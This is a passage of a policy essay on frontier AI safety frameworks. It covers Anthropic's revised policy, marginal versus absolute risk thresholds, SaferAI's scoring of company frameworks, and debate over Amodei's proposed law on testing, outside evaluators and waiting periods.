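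Both complaints are right, and Anthropic's history suggests how to weigh them. It had defined the ASL-3 safeguards in detail, and it says the policy led it to build better filters against weapons misuse and to have all the safeguards in place by May 2025. It had left the higher levels largely undefined, and when models approached them, the company concluded that some of the protection it had in mind might be impossible without help from governments. Since only the clearly defined level worked, this history is as much an argument for writing better thresholds, with a rule for inconclusive tests, as for giving them up.

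One clear advantage of overall arguments is that outsiders can say exactly what is wrong with them. METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports are much more informative than a verdict on whether a threshold has been crossed. But a bad review doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop, since its policy sets no level of risk at which it must stop. Williams and Freund add that the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances. They disliked the new policy at first but later changed their minds, because they think an honest account of what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep.

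### Absolute or marginal risk

A developer can assess the total risk its model poses, or only the marginal risk, which is what the model adds to the risk from existing systems. Most of the debate is about clauses that let a company relax its safeguards, or decline to strengthen them, because a rival has been less careful. OpenAI's and Google's policies both allow this.

Anthropic has broadened its clause over time. According to Williams and Freund, the first version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second applied whenever a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic promised in that case to press the US government for regulation. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if other developers do or if it has a clear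 lead, whereas it used to start from strong future safeguards that it could lower if others didn't match them.

As a check, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must approve the Risk Report if a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards if they cost about the same, so comparing itself with rivals can raise its standards as well as lower them.

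Such clauses exist because of a collective action problem. Suppose a careless company's public model has a 2% chance a year of contributing to a catastrophe, and an equally capable model from a careful company would add 0.1 percentage points. If the careful company holds back, it lowers the public's annual risk only from 2.1% to 2%, while it loses customers, researchers and influence, and the careless company leads the field.

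However, if every company reasons this way, their releases can together push the risk past the limit. Suppose the total risk starts at 1% a year, which everyone agrees is the most the public should bear, and each company treats an addition of up to 0.2 percentage points as too small to matter. After 20 releases the total could be 5%, five times the agreed maximum, even though no company has broken its rule. An absolute limit of 1% would have ruled out the first release.

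When OpenAI chooses which dangers to track, it guards against this drift by comparing them with what was possible with the tools of 2021. Its clause on relaxing safeguards compares OpenAI with what rivals are doing at the time, so it has no fixed baseline.

Marginal estimates are also easy to skew. A company that can release a model only by showing that it adds little risk has a reason to reach that conclusion, as Williams and Freund point out about the old escape clause. It is probably better to estimate and publish both figures, as Anthropic's Risk Reports are supposed to do. A company could then say openly that the industry's total risk is too high even as it goes ahead. Williams and Freund doubt that such a statement would alarm people as much as an actual pause, and they are probably right.

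### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI tried to measure how much companies promise in their frameworks. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores came with supporting quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement.

Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best practices found among the 12 would score 54%, three times the median.

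| Part of risk management | Median score | Score from copying the best of each |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation: tolerances and thresholds | 17% | 39% |

The bottom row matters most here. Even a company that adopted every good practice in the industry would score lowest on stating how much risk it accepts and tying its thresholds to that amount. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored near zero on looking for dangers they hadn't already listed, and safeguards against loss of control were mostly descriptions of research still to do. Governance gaps are easier to close, since any company can appoint a risk officer or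 involve its internal auditors, but the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero.

Stelling and colleagues assessed whether commitments were present in a company's document, and acknowledge that they did not judge the quality of those commitments or whether the company keeps them. A score of 18% therefore does not measure how safe a company is, and a careful company with few written commitments would score badly. The criteria come from industries with decades of practice, the scoring involves judgement, and Anthropic, Google and Meta have all revised their frameworks since the study first appeared in December 2025. The study is better evidence of what outsiders can hold companies to, which is little. Phrases such as "may consider" make it hard to tell whether a company has broken a commitment.

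California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company that promises something specific takes on more legal risk than one that promises to act "as appropriate". Unless the law also specifies what a framework must contain, the fines give companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

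### Who should decide

Companies know their models best but also profit from them. Outside evaluators have less to gain from a release, but so far they have mostly seen what companies agreed to show them. Governments can bind every company at once, which would solve the collective action problem, but they know least about the models and move slowly.

Amodei's November essay proposes a combination of the three. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Instead the essay outlines a law with five parts, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises. It would cover only companies at or near the frontier:

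- They would assess risk whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed third parties would test models and could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
- A company would wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
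- Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept up.

The fifth part would restore the requirement to halt at a fixed threshold, which Anthropic gave up in February, and extend it to Anthropic's rivals. This is consistent with the company's reasoning, because if stopping alone is pointless, the remedy is a rule that makes everyone stop. Williams and Freund had said in the spring that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

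The second and third parts may matter as much. A bank can't turn away supervisors because it dislikes their questions, whereas METR needs a company's cooperation to get access. If the law guaranteed access, evaluators could be blunter and companies could withhold less.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to suit themselves. In remarks quoted by VandeHei and Allen, he argues that the requirements are fixed costs, which a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb, but that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting. If compliance cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $20 billion and would bankrupt one with $10 million.

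The proposal seems to avoid this problem by exempting companies far from the frontier, but someone has to define the frontier, and small models bring their own dangers. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about models that people can download and modify until few safeguards remain. A law that leaves those models out misses a real risk, but if it includes them, Sacks's complaint about costs becomes justified. A threshold based on tested ability would handle this better than one based on company size, though the tests also cost money.

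Sacks's alternative is product liability without a system of official approval, as Constantin (2026) reported in September in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harms that no law lists, and it doesn't require a regulator to predict the dangers. It works less well for the largest harms, because courts act afterwards and few companies could pay for hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with Amodei's view that regulation should add to liability and never replace it.

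Others suspect the companies' motives but want more regulation. After Amodei's first essay, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants rules but would not leave them to Anthropic and OpenAI. This version of the capture objection is more useful, because a company's interest in a rule is a reason to have someone else draft it but is little evidence of whether the rule is needed.

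Other critics think the plan is too weak. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a waiting period of only 14 days, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls wholly inadequate. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had written in September of the benefits of gaining an extra year or two. The estimated delays are short because research would continue during the wait with an AI model only slightly behind. That reasoning is simple and probably right, though the estimates depend on a speculative forecasting model.

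Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Because the delay sets the company back, the plan is harder to dismiss as a trick against competitors, though this can't settle what the law should be.

No government had adopted the plan by early December. The leading companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two proposals from November. California's would provide for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in the laboratories. In Congress, an updated FRONTIER Act would set a federal minimum that states could exceed and recognise recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk in its own right.
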